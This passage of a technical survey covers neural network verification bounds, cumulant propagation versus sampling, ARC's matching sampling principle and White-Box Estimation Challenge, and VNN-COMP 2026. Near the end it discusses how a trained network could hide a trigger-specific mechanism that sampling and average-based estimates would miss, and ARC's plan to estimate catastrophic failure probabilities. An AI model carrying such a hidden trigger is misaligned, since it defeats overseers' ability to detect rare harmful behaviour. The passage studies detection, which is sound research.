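For some tasks, no ReLU network can have tight enough IBP intervals. Mirman and colleagues consider a classifier whose output should be negative at -2 and 2 and positive at 0, and should keep each sign up to the midpoints, -1 and 1. Since a ReLU network is continuous, its output must be 0 at both midpoints. Mirman and colleagues prove that for any such network, there is an interval [a, b] strictly between -1 and 1 for which IBP's output range includes 0. IBP therefore cannot prove that the output is positive throughout [a, b], although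 it is.

They present this as an explanation for why classifiers with provable guarantees are so much less accurate than ordinary ones. The theorem is too narrow to explain the gap in accuracy by itself, because it requires proofs all the way to the midpoints. The task becomes possible if the proofs stop just short of them. The function 1 - |x| is at least 0.01 on [-0.99, 0.99] and has the right signs near the other two points, so by the 2020 theorem with a tolerance of 0.005, there is a network for which IBP can prove all three.

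The limits are stricter with only one hidden layer. Suppose the points are 2 apart and their target outputs alternate between 1 and -1. If an interval proof must cover a distance α on each side of every point, no such network can handle 2/α + 5 or more points, with 2/α rounded up. For α = 0.1, that is 25 points. Without the interval proof, one hidden layer can classify any number of points correctly up to the midpoints between them. The proof fails for many points because a zigzag through them needs another neuron at every turn. Far along the line, the active neurons' slopes nearly cancel in the true output, but IBP adds their absolute values.

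### The limits of linear relaxations

CROWN and similar methods track cancellation in the linear steps, so they avoid much of this looseness. But Hadi Salman and others showed in 2019 that methods of this kind, which relax each neuron separately, can't give tighter bounds than the triangle relaxation, the tightest relaxation of a single ReLU. In the small network, the triangle relaxation gave an upper bound of 1.5, while the true maximum was 1.

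Rewriting the network does not always remove the barrier. The larger of two numbers is max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a - b). If both numbers lie between 0 and 1, the triangle's upper line gives

max(a, b) ≤ b + (a - b + 1)/2 = (a + b + 1)/2

which can be as high as 1.5. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network computes this function in a way that makes the triangle relaxation exact on every box. This is striking because the exact range is so easy to find. The function never decreases as its inputs grow, so running it at the lowest and highest corners of the box is enough.

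Relaxing several neurons together helps, and it can be exact for any function of one variable made of finitely many straight pieces. With more inputs, however, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, prove that even the tightest possible relaxation of each whole layer can fail. In their example, two hidden neurons can take the values (2, 0) or (0, 2), but never (1, 1). A convex relaxation has to include (1, 1) anyway, because it is halfway between two possible points. The rest of the network computes

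|u1 - 1| + |u2 - 1|

where u1 and u2 are the two neurons' values. This is at least 1 at every point the neurons can reach, but it is 0 at (1, 1), so the relaxation cannot prove a lower limit above 0. Multiplying the output by T turns the error of 1 into an error of at least T, so there is no general limit on how loose the bound can be. Mao and colleagues extend their result to relaxations that cover any fixed number of layers together, and to networks with sigmoid or tanh activations.

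There are two ways to make multi-neuron relaxations exact. One is to add neurons that tighten the relaxation without changing the network's function. The number required grows only polynomially, but this method cannot make single-neuron relaxations exact. The other is to divide the input set into convex pieces and bound each one, which takes fewer pieces than with single-neuron relaxations. Exact verification is still NP-hard, so finding the extra neurons, computing the relaxation or handling all the pieces must still take a great deal of time on some networks.

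### What the cumulant theorems promise

Making a random network wider loosens IBP's bounds but makes cumulant propagation more accurate. IBP's bounds must cover the case where all n random terms add up in the same direction, while cumulant propagation relies on most of them canceling.

Wu and colleagues prove two theorems about random MLPs with standard Gaussian inputs and independent Gaussian weights of variance 2/n. In the first, the basic algorithm estimates each output's mean in O(n²/ε²) time, with a squared error of O(ε²) when averaged over the random weights. Sampling has the same error and running time, since it needs about 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each. In the second, the factorized algorithm reduces the time to O(n/ε²), which is n times faster than sampling, provided that ε² is at most on the order of 1/n².

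Both theorems assume that the depth stays fixed as the width grows and that ε does not shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n. They also require polynomial activation functions, which excludes the ReLU, although Wu and colleagues expect that more work would extend the proofs to general activation functions. The constants can depend on the depth, so the theorems do not establish an advantage over sampling at any particular width.

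The running times follow from how the error depends on K, the highest order of cumulant that the algorithm tracks. The mean squared error is on the order of 1/n^K, and the basic algorithm takes on the order of n^(K+1) operations. For K = 2 and n = 256, ignoring constants, it takes as much computation as 256 runs of the network but is as accurate as sampling with 65,536 runs. Sampling therefore needs n times as much computation for the same accuracy. But K has to be a whole number, so a slightly stricter error target can require raising K by one, which takes n times as much computation. The first theorem covers this unfavorable case, in which the advantage over sampling disappears. The factorized algorithm restores the advantage by reducing the computation by a factor of n when K is at least 3.

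Depth is harder to analyze. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error, divided by the variance of a single run, is at most

c(L/n)^K

where L is the number of hidden layers and c depends only on K. On the same scale, sampling with N runs has an error of 1/N at any depth. If the conjectured limit is close to the true error, doubling the depth at K = 3 makes the error eight times larger. Wu and colleagues do not know whether any method of this type can match sampling as the depth grows without limit, or in a network of fixed width as the error target approaches zero.

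The theorems are also weaker for rare events, because they limit absolute error rather than relative error. When the true probability is 10^-9, always answering 0 has a squared error of only 10^-18. Sampling also becomes more accurate in absolute terms as events get rarer, because the variance of a single run is about p for an event of probability p. To guarantee an estimate within 10% of p = 10^-9 from a squared error of 1/n^K with n = 256, cumulant propagation would need K = 9 and, ignoring constants, several hundred thousand times as many operations as sampling. It may do much better in practice, but the theorems don't show that it will.

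### Advice about a network's structure

The Alignment Research Center accepts that no efficient method is likely to be accurate on every network. In an appendix to its post on tail risk, it argues that an estimate can still be good enough if it uses all the information that went into choosing the network.

It illustrates this with 3-SAT. A random assignment satisfies a clause with three different variables with probability 7/8. For one example formula with three clauses and five variables, treating the clauses as independent gives an estimate of (7/8)³, or about 0.67. The true fraction of satisfying assignments is 20/32, or 0.625. The estimate is exactly right on average over random formulas, but it could be very poor for a formula chosen because it has many solutions. That choice would depend on information that the estimate ignores, so the center hopes to build up a better estimate alongside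 the process that chooses the formula. For a neural network, this means starting with an estimate for random weights and updating it throughout training.

Another of the center's examples shows what such information could be. The first layer of a network computes a complicated yes-or-no function h(x), which is 1 on half of all inputs. The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two answers agree, which they always do. A method that models one layer at a time doesn't track how the first answer was computed, so it treats the two answers as independent coin flips and estimates the mean output at 0.5 instead of 1. One piece of advice, that both layers compute the same function, corrects the error.

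The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* turns this idea into a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. For every network architecture, there should be an estimator that does at least as well as sampling on every choice of weights, given a suitable explanation of the network's structure. The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights and need not be understandable to people. The estimator must be "mechanistic", meaning that it derives its estimate from the network's structure instead of generalizing from samples. The center has no formal definition of this term, so the principle is not yet a precise mathematical statement.

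A simple version of the principle would be trivial, because the explanation could just state the answer. The center therefore splits the input into a context c and a remainder x, and asks for the mean output M(c, x) over x in a randomly chosen context. There can be far too many contexts for the explanation to list all the answers. In the time that 1/ε² runs would take, the estimator has to achieve

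average over c of (estimate - mean over x)² ≤ ε² × average over c of the variance over x

The principle is only that a good explanation exists. A more practical version also requires an algorithm that finds the explanation by following the training process, in about the time training takes. Neither version requires the estimator to check the explanation, so a false explanation could produce a wrong estimate without warning. The center considers a version with checking but doesn't expect it to be feasible in practice, because it would multiply the estimator's running time by the number of weights.

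Matching sampling would not be enough for rare events. If an event has probability p in every context, always answering 0 gives a squared error of p², while the variance is about p. Answering 0 therefore meets the requirement as long as ε² is larger than about p, which is the case until the estimator has time for about 1/p runs. An estimator could satisfy the principle and still report no risk from a one-in-a-billion failure unless it had time for about a billion runs. The center expects a mechanistic estimator that always matches sampling to do much better on trained networks, because they have much structure to exploit, but it has not proved this.

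So far, the evidence for the principle comes mainly from random problems, where no explanation is needed. Wu and colleagues' first theorem is one such case, and the center reports others, including random logic formulas. The center has also made partial progress on networks with a very wide hidden layer and a trained second layer of weights. It does not expect cumulant propagation to work for these networks, because in the worst case the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones.

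Helpful explanations may not always exist, and may be impossible to find even when they do. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, note that cryptography can make a model's workings unreadable in the worst case. An explanation could include the secret behind the encryption, but someone with only the weights may be unable to recover that secret.

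The conjecture in the paper's title concerns random circuits that turn 3n bits into 3n bits, and the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. If the outputs were independent and random, a circuit would have this property with probability of about e^(-2^n), or e^(-1024) for n = 10. The conjecture is that some fast program accepts a short explanation for every circuit with the property, but accepts no explanation for at least 99% of random circuits.

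To ask the same question about neural networks, Dunbar and Aaronson need random networks whose outputs for different inputs are almost independent. In their approximation for wide, deep networks, this happens exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and has a mean of zero under a standard Gaussian. Tanh meets both conditions, but ReLU does so only if its mean of about 0.4 is subtracted. Without this subtraction, the outputs for different inputs become more alike as the network gets deeper. Dunbar and Aaronson write that the no-coincidence conjecture, if true, would be evidence that rare behavior leaves detectable structure. If it is false, circuits that nobody can explain may be common, and the two would expect to find some inside AI models.

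## Experiments on random networks

The theorems on cumulant propagation do not show whether it beats sampling on ReLU networks of practical size, so Wu and colleagues measured the error on networks up to 256 neurons wide. They found large gains over sampling in shallow networks. Sampling did better in a later public contest, which used much deeper networks.

### The gain over sampling

Wu and colleagues tested networks with random weights, 2 to 12 hidden layers, and widths from 4 to 256. The task was to estimate the mean of every output for standard Gaussian inputs. No formula gives the true means, so they ran the networks on 2^34 (about 17 billion) random inputs and used the average outputs as the reference values. They repeated each test with five random sets of weights.

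They divided every squared error by the variance of a single run, so sampling with N runs has an error of 1/N and the reference averages have an error of about 6 × 10^-11. They measured computation in arithmetic operations.

At width 256 with two hidden layers, the factorized algorithm's squared error was about 1,000 times lower than that of sampling with the same number of operations. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times lower. Sampling's squared error is inversely proportional to the number of runs, so sampling would need that many times more computation to match the algorithm. With eight hidden layers, the algorithm became less accurate than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants.

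Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the inputs evenly instead of drawing them independently, is a stronger competitor to propagation than ordinary sampling. In these tests, it reduced the error by a factor of 1 to 10, but it was still much less accurate than propagation in the shallow networks.

The measurements also fit the predicted scaling. With four hidden layers, the error fell roughly as 1/n^K in wide networks, where n is the width and K is the highest order of cumulant that the algorithm tracks. At width 256, the error grew roughly as the K-th power of the depth once the networks were deep enough. In narrow networks, however, raising K sometimes made the estimate worse, and the algorithm gives no warning when this happens.

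Networks with GELU or tanh activations gave similar results. The tanh networks needed biases, because without them the mean of every output is zero by symmetry and does not need to be estimated.

### Repairs and running time

Propagating cumulants alone does not produce these gains. Wu and colleagues also ran a version without their two corrections (power cumulants and the extra sum for odd K). At K = 1, for example, this version assumes that every neuron's input has a variance of 1. Its error stopped falling as the networks got wider, and at width 256 it was no longer competitive with sampling.

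Measured by running time on Nvidia B200 GPUs, the algorithms still beat sampling on networks with two hidden layers, but they generally did worse relative to sampling than when measured by operation count. One reason is that the programs spent most of their time on a small share of the operations, which ran inefficiently in Python.

Another reason is that the operation counts leave out duplicated work. A third-order cumulant has the same value whatever the order of its three neurons, but the programs computed every ordering. Wu and colleagues did not write software that avoids this duplication, but their published counts assume it. For the basic algorithm's linear step at K = 4, the count is about 5/32 of the operations the program performed. They expect better code to close much of the gap, but until someone writes it, the largest gains are in operation counts rather than running time.

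### Rare events

To test low probability estimation, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold function that returns 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The mean of this function is the probability that the input exceeds 3. The networks had width 256 and four hidden layers, counting the threshold layer. The researchers used 205 random seeds and sorted the results by true probability into seven groups, each covering a factor of ten.

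The factorized algorithm at K = 3 took about as many operations as sampling with N = 5,695 runs. For events 100 times rarer than 1/N, or about one in 570,000, its relative error was under 30%. With sampling, about 99 times in 100, such an event doesn't occur in any of the 5,695 runs, and the estimate is 0. Otherwise it usually occurs once, and the estimate is about 100 times too high. The root-mean-square relative error of sampling is therefore about 1,000%, compared with 100% for always answering 0. Reducing it to 30% would take about six million runs.

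Wu and colleagues compared the algorithm with two stronger ways of using samples. One estimates the mean and variance of the threshold's input from samples and assumes the input is Gaussian. The other also estimates the third cumulant. For events with probability below 1/N, cumulant propagation did best, followed by sampling with a third cumulant and then sampling with the Gaussian assumption. Third cumulants therefore help with rare events, and propagation computed them more accurately than sampling did.

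The algorithm outperformed every alternative until the probability fell to about one in 57 million, nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N. For rare enough events, no method did much better than estimating 0. A probability of one in a billion is about 176,000 times smaller than 1/N, well outside the range where the algorithm had an advantage.

The 30% figure is an average over networks with similar probabilities, so the error for one network can be larger, and it doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates. Such tests become harder as events get rarer. A one-in-a-billion event occurs about 17 times in 2^34 runs, which would measure its probability only to within about a quarter of its true value.

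### A contest with deeper networks

In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center and AIcrowd, a company that runs machine learning contests, invited others to improve on these algorithms. The center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that the existing methods "break down as the depth grows". Contestants write a program that takes the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the mean output of every neuron in the last hidden layer. They may use any method, including sampling, but the center strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

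The warm-up round used networks of width 256 with 8 hidden layers. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) raised the depth to 32 and set a budget of 2.72 × 10^11 operations per network, enough for about 65,000 ordinary forward passes. The score was the squared error multiplied by the fraction of the budget used, with a minimum multiplier of 0.1, so using less than a tenth of the budget did not improve the score further.

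AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling. The organizers therefore made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower (width 1,024, depth 16) to give propagation a better chance.

Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026. The prizes depend on a new evaluation with networks contestants have not seen. The Phase 1 evaluation was still in progress when Phase 2 opened. One participant said winners would be announced on 15 November, but neither organizer appears to have published final results for either phase by early December. The detailed figures for Phase 1 therefore come from participants, mostly for networks on the public leaderboard.

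*Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) describes one of the most thorough propagation entries in the contest. The program carries means, second moments and a compressed set of third cumulants through all 32 layers, and applies corrections learned from 499,000 random networks. Its squared error was 1.6 × 10^-5, compared with 3.8 × 10^-6 for quasi-Monte Carlo sampling with the same number of operations. Pepper concluded that no one could yet predict the means more accurately than by running the network many times, which was the contest's goal.

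*Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* describes an entry that adds fitted coefficients to Wu and colleagues' algorithm. At each layer, it rebuilds the most important fourth-order effects from at most four patterns, so it doesn't have to store all the fourth cumulants. *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, by the participant jamesrahenry (2026), reports the team's comparison on 30 new networks. The entry's error was 48% lower than that of the full fourth-order algorithm, with roughly 1/200 of the computation, but still eight times that of a structured sampling method.

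These networks have no biases, so doubling the input doubles every neuron's output. Structured sampling uses this property to calculate the effect of the input's length exactly and sample only its direction. Several teams chose the same 66,048 directions, made up of 129 sets of 256 mutually perpendicular directions, together with their opposites. Any two directions from different sets meet at an angle whose cosine is 1/16 or -1/16. With this design, skye_nygaard (2026) reached an error of 2.4 × 10^-7, compared with 6.5 × 10^-7 for the contest's plain sampling reference.

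| Method | Share of budget | Squared error (× 10^-7) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian covariance propagation (Pepper) | 1% | 591 |
| Learned cumulant propagation (Pepper) | 9% | 163 |
| Quasi-Monte Carlo, same operations (Pepper) | 9% | 38 |
| Compressed fourth-order propagation (Team Puffi) | about 60% | 27 |
| Plain sampling reference | about 100% | 6.5 |
| Structured sampling (skye_nygaard) | 64% | 2.4 |
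| Leading public entry, method unpublished | 51% | 0.36 |

These figures come from slightly different sets of networks, but most of the gaps are too large for that to explain.

The team behind the leading entry has not published its method, so nobody outside the team can tell whether it uses sampling or propagation. Another participant proved that, in the limit of infinite width, no fixed set of 66,048 directions with nonnegative weights can noticeably improve on the structured design. The leading entry's error is far lower than that design's, which suggests, as jamesrahenry notes, that the entry adapts to each network or uses negative weights.

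Public scores can also be misleading. Contestants received scores on the same 50 networks throughout Phase 1 and could tune their programs to them. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner pointed to an entry that used exactly the same number of operations on every private network but varying numbers on the public ones. A later rescoring removed two entries whose errors were too low for any published technique to explain. The write-ups are a selective sample. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, one participant found 864 submissions that scored better than their own, nearly all of them undocumented.

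The contest cannot refute the center's expectation, because that expectation concerned the best possible algorithm. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) made a related conjecture that some mechanistic estimator always beats sampling by at least a logarithmic factor. The paper gave estimators that do so for several problems, including estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logic formula, but an internal OpenAI model then found a counterexample to the general conjecture. The counterexample does not refute the center's matching sampling principle, which requires only that a mechanistic estimator do at least as well as sampling.

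### Why propagation fell behind

Propagation is less accurate in deeper networks because its errors build up from layer to layer. The random weights in these networks keep signals at about the same size, and the participant hyojun_kwon found that they do the same to errors in the means. Each layer also adds a new error. Sampling avoids this buildup because it runs each sample through the actual network.

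Third-order cumulants helped less as depth increased. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, hyojun_kwon measured a 46-fold gain from the organizers' third-order method at depth 4 but only a 1.3-fold gain at depth 32, where the method was also unstable. The fourth-order method ran out of memory at that depth on a machine with 122 gigabytes. Consistent with this pattern, Team Puffi found that error grew as depth to the power 2.7 for the third-order method and 4.1 for the fourth-order method, close to the powers of 3 and 4 that Wu and colleagues conjecture.

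The large compute budget also favored sampling. In a comparison by jamesrahenry at width 256 and depth 32, a basic analytic method was about as accurate as plain sampling with 512 runs, which took roughly the same amount of computation. The contest allowed about 65,000 runs, which reduces sampling's squared error by a factor of 127. A larger budget doesn't change the analytic method's answer, so improving it means tracking more information.

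Pepper calculated that propagating the full set of third cumulants through all 32 layers would take 1.4 to 3.4 times as many operations as the contest allowed, so Pepper's program kept only those in which one neuron appears twice. This reduces n³ numbers to n². In the deeper layers, the program's estimates explained about half of the variation in the true values, compared with 93% when it propagated the full set.

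To find the source of the error, Pepper also gave the program correct values that a real entry could not know. Supplying each neuron's true third and fourth cumulants cut the squared error of a simple version from 1.1 × 10^-4 to 2.1 × 10^-7. The formulas for passing cumulants through a ReLU therefore work well at this depth, and the difficulty is getting accurate cumulants to put into them. Supplying true means and covariances at every layer instead gave an error of 8.1 × 10^-7. That would beat quasi-Monte Carlo sampling by a factor of 4.7 at equal compute, but would not beat plain sampling that used the whole compute budget.

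Correcting one part of a propagation method can make its final estimate less accurate. When the participant trim_qewas replaced the estimated variances in a tuned method with the true ones, the final error became 8.5 times larger, because the method's constants had compensated for the errors in its variances. An accurate final estimate is therefore weak evidence that a method describes the intermediate layers correctly.

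Multiplying the second-order method's estimates by 0.992 reduced their squared error about threefold, which matched full third-order propagation with 1/500 of the computation. Other participants arrived at nearly the same number, but nobody has derived it from theory, and there is no reason to expect it to work on a network with a different depth or with trained weights. The Alignment Research Center is more interested in mechanistic methods than in those that rely heavily on sampling or fine-tuned constants, according to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*.

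Phase 2 should suit propagation much better because the ratio of depth to width falls from 1/8 to 1/64. If the error scales like its conjectured limit, it falls by a factor of 64 for second-order propagation and 512 for third-order propagation, relative to the variance of a single run. In jamesrahenry's comparison, the depth at which sampling overtook the analytic method rose from under 24 layers at width 64 to at least 48 at width 1,024. But the Phase 2 budget again allows about 65,000 runs. Wu and colleagues' operation counts imply that even the factorized third-order algorithm would take about four times that budget, so contestants still had to compress it.

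### Correcting samples with analytic estimates

Analytic estimates can also make sampling more accurate, through a technique known as control variates. Suppose c is a quantity that tends to rise and fall with the output y, and that its true mean is known. If the average of c over the samples is too high, the average of y is probably too high as well. The corrected estimate is

average of y - β × (average of c - true mean of c)

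The best β multiplies the variance by 1 - ρ², where ρ is the correlation between y and c.

In the small network, the sum s = x1 + x2 has a true mean of 0 and a squared correlation with y of 0.76. Using s as a control variate with β = 13/32 removes 76% of the variance, so the estimate needs only about a quarter as many samples for the same precision. But an error in the assumed mean of s biases the estimate. Taking that mean to be 0.1 would put the estimate of y off by about 0.04, regardless of the number of samples.

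In a deep network, c can be the output of neurons in a middle layer, with propagation supplying their means. Later layers correlate more closely with the final output, but propagation estimates their means less accurately. The participant mliston found that later layers always worked better when the means were almost exact and always worked worse when the means came from a simple analytic method. With almost exact means, a correction at layer 24 removed 45% of the squared error.

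The best place for the correction was therefore fairly early in the network. *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that hyojun_kwon reduced the error 2.4-fold with a correction at layer 6, on networks not used for tuning. Knowing the exact means one layer before the end would have reduced it 110-fold. The correction helped less when added to structured sampling. Team Puffi's correction at layer 9 lowered the error by 18% on average and helped on 34 of 50 networks.

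These combinations also weaken the statistical guarantee that comes with sampling, because a confidence interval accounts for sampling noise but not for an error in the analytic mean. Once that error is larger than the sampling noise, drawing more samples narrows the interval without bringing it closer to the true value.

### What random weights leave out

Random networks test the mathematics of propagation under favorable conditions, because their neurons' inputs are close to Gaussian. If an algorithm fails on them, the cause is the algorithm itself or the compute it requires, rather than unusual structure produced by training. The failures at depth 32 therefore help identify what still needs fixing.

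The successes are harder to extend to trained networks, because random networks have no learned features or deliberately hidden behavior. In Wu and colleagues' rare-event test, the event was an unusually large value of a nearly Gaussian quantity, and the shape of the distribution near its center helps to predict such values. A trained network could instead contain a separate mechanism that responds only to a particular trigger, and the network's ordinary behavior might reveal little about how often that trigger occurs.

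Sampling's success in the contest is equally weak evidence about rare failures, because the contest scored only average outputs. If a trigger raised one output by 10 on one input in a billion, the mean would change by 10^-8. The leading public entry had a typical error of about 2 × 10^-4, so an entry could win the contest and miss the trigger completely.

ARC compares its results on random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. It expects the inductive step, which deals with training, to be much harder. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the plan for that step, in which researchers would watch for structure as training adds it, use that structure to improve an estimate of the probability of catastrophic failure, and then train the model to lower that estimate.

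Wu and colleagues tried a small version of training against an estimate. They trained a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher network of width 16, both with four hidden layers. Treating the two as one larger network let them estimate the average squared difference between outputs A and B without running any samples:

E[(A - B)²] = (E[A] - E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) - 2Cov(A, B)

They trained the student for 256 steps, propagating means and covariances to estimate the right side and adjusting the weights to reduce it. For comparison, they trained another student in the ordinary way, with 36 random inputs per step so that both methods used about the same amount of compute. Propagation worked, but it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. One possible reason is that the student's weights stop being random as soon as training begins. Another is that propagation can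 make a similar error at every step, while errors from random samples tend to cancel out over many steps.

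## Tests on trained networks

Researchers have tested sound methods far more often than moment methods on trained networks. The broadest test is an annual competition whose organizers run every verifier on the same problems. Each problem consists of a trained network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit.

### The verification competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that the main track had 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines α-CROWN and β-CROWN with branch and bound. It solved 94% of the problems, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 92%. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

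| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifiers, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
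| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

Almost a third of the problems concern the sentence classifiers, which have only one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Without them, the winner's share falls to 91%. The designers also left out images that a basic version of CROWN could already verify from several image benchmarks, and images with known counterexamples from the vision transformer benchmark. The 94% therefore measures progress on selected problems, not how often verification would succeed on a network from industry.

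The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved every property of VGG-16, including some that allow changes to a single pixel and others that allow changes to all pixels. The vision transformers have at most three layers and classify only about 60% of unaltered photographs correctly, yet α,β-CROWN failed on more than a third of their properties. These networks use attention, whose products and softmax are hard to bound.

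Some problems that were once difficult are now routine. The first verifiers for ACAS Xu took seconds to days per property and left some unfinished, but three programs now solve all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes each. Although exact verification is NP-hard, four programs also solved all 100 problems in a benchmark of networks that encode 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables.

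### Training a network so that its bounds are tight

The standard test for image classifiers uses CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. Color values run from 0 to 255, and the verifier must prove that the classification stays the same when every value can change by up to 2, or by up to 8 in a harder version. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier succeeds.

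Ordinarily trained networks can classify well over 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but small deliberate changes to the images easily make them misclassify. Adversarial training helps by searching for harmful changes and training the network on them. A network that Melis and colleagues trained this way classified 88.7% of images correctly when they were unaltered and 72.4% under a strong set of attacks. However, the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images, given 1,000 seconds per image. Melis and colleagues list the certified accuracy as about zero, although zero out of ten is compatible with a true rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence.

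Certified training closes much of this gap by including the network's bounds in the training objective. Training reduces a number called the loss, which for two classes is log(1 + e^(-m)), where the margin m is the right class's score minus the other's. Suppose the margin is 3 on the original image and 1 after the worst permitted change, but IBP can prove only that it is at least -2. The corresponding losses are 0.05, 0.31 and 2.13. Ordinary training reduces the loss of 0.05, while certified training with IBP reduces the loss of 2.13. Reducing that loss requires a network that resists changes to the image and has weights for which IBP is tight, meaning weights that rely little on cancellation.

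This restriction reduces accuracy, so recent methods combine the two objectives. One of them, MTL-IBP, takes a weighted average of the loss under attack and the IBP loss. If an attack finds a margin of 1.2, the loss under attack is 0.26, and with a 1% weight on the IBP loss, the average is 0.28. This is below the true worst-case loss of 0.31, so the training objective is no longer a sound bound. The final guarantee is unaffected because a verifier checks the trained network separately.

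| Training method | Permitted change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (Melis and colleagues) | 2 steps | 88.7% | about 0 |
| IBP, earlier benchmark | 2 steps | 67.5% | 56.0% |
| AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues) | 2 steps | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| MTL-IBP (Ladner and colleagues) | 2 steps | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| Adversarial (Melis and colleagues) | 8 steps | 73.6% | about 0 |
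| IBP, earlier benchmark | 8 steps | 48.5% | 35.3% |
| AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues) | 8 steps | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| MTL-IBP (Ladner and colleagues) | 8 steps | 57.2% | 35.5% |

AD-CERT trains a network to imitate an adversarially trained one while keeping its IBP bounds tight. In Melis and colleagues' comparison, the best certified accuracy for changes of 8 steps was 40.4%, achieved by SortNet, a specialized architecture without ReLUs.

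Certified accuracy can understate how robust a network is. The MTL-IBP network for 2 steps has a certified accuracy of 66.0%, but the verifier ran out of time on another 6.6% of images, so its true robust accuracy is between 66.0% and 72.6%. For a wider version of the same network, the range is 60.3% to 74.6%. The wider network may therefore be more robust, even though its certified accuracy is 5.7 points lower.

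### Why loose bounds can train better

Melis and colleagues report that plain IBP has consistently outperformed training based on linear relaxations, even though tighter relaxations follow the true worst case more closely and so should in principle make better training objectives. As an explanation, they cite Nikola Jovanović and others (2022), who argued that tighter relaxations can make the loss discontinuous and harder to optimize.

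DeepPoly's rule for choosing lines shows how a jump can arise. For a ReLU whose input lies between -1 and slightly less than 1, the rule gives a lower line of slope 0, so the lower limit on the output is 0. If a tiny change in the weights moves the upper end slightly above 1, the rule gives a line of slope 1 and the lower limit drops to -1. Training follows the gradient of the loss, which doesn't reflect such a jump. IBP's limits can change slope abruptly as the weights change, but they never jump.

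Kaulen and colleagues found in 2026 that poor tuning had distorted many comparisons between training methods. They searched 300 combinations of settings per benchmark and compared the methods across the full range of trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. For changes of 2 steps, CROWN-IBP, an older method that uses CROWN for the final bounds and IBP for the hidden layers, gained nearly six points of ordinary accuracy over its best published result, which shows that tuning can matter more than a new method. Melis and colleagues compared AD-CERT with an MTL-IBP network that had 78.8% ordinary and 64.4% certified accuracy, but the newer MTL-IBP network in the table beats AD-CERT on both measures.

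In the re-evaluation, loose bounds seem to help mainly when the permitted changes are large. CROWN-IBP training can shift gradually from CROWN's bounds to IBP's looser ones. For changes of 8 steps, the best results required ending with almost pure IBP, but for 2 steps it was better to keep more of CROWN's tighter bounds. Progress on large changes has nearly stalled, and a carefully tuned version of IBP, with training improvements from 2021, is still among the best methods when ordinary accuracy has priority.

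Even these results are somewhat optimistic, because researchers commonly choose their settings based on accuracy on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues used separate images for this choice, every method's results on CIFAR-10 got worse.

### When a proof does not hold for the program

A sound method can still produce a false proof if its software has a bug, and ordinary benchmarks are bad at revealing such bugs. In the 2026 competition, a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, while the overall winner reported 123. ACT's result could be a real advance or an error. Nobody knows the right answers, and the designers had removed the images with known counterexamples, even though those images could have exposed a false proof. ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks.

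In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built verification problems by training networks to have counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. A verifier that reports a proof for one of these problems must be wrong, and the benchmark exposed bugs in leading verifiers. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* uses problems built so that the property is known to hold or fail. These tests revealed another bug and several issues with numerical tolerances.

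The 2026 competition included 60 problems of the SoundnessBench type. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45 of them, while PyRAT, which came third overall, found only 7. The winner's only penalty in the main track came from this benchmark, which the winning team had designed. Verifiers are penalized both for false proofs and for claiming a violation without a valid counterexample. The verifier Agate received 955 penalties, and its developer attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

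One entrant, SobolBox, was unsound by design. It runs the network on well-spread inputs, searches for extreme outputs and treats the range it finds as the true range. The organizers accepted 204 of its claims that a property holds, and it received only two penalties. Acceptance means only that no other program produced a valid counterexample, so this record is weak evidence that the accepted claims have no hard-to-find violations.

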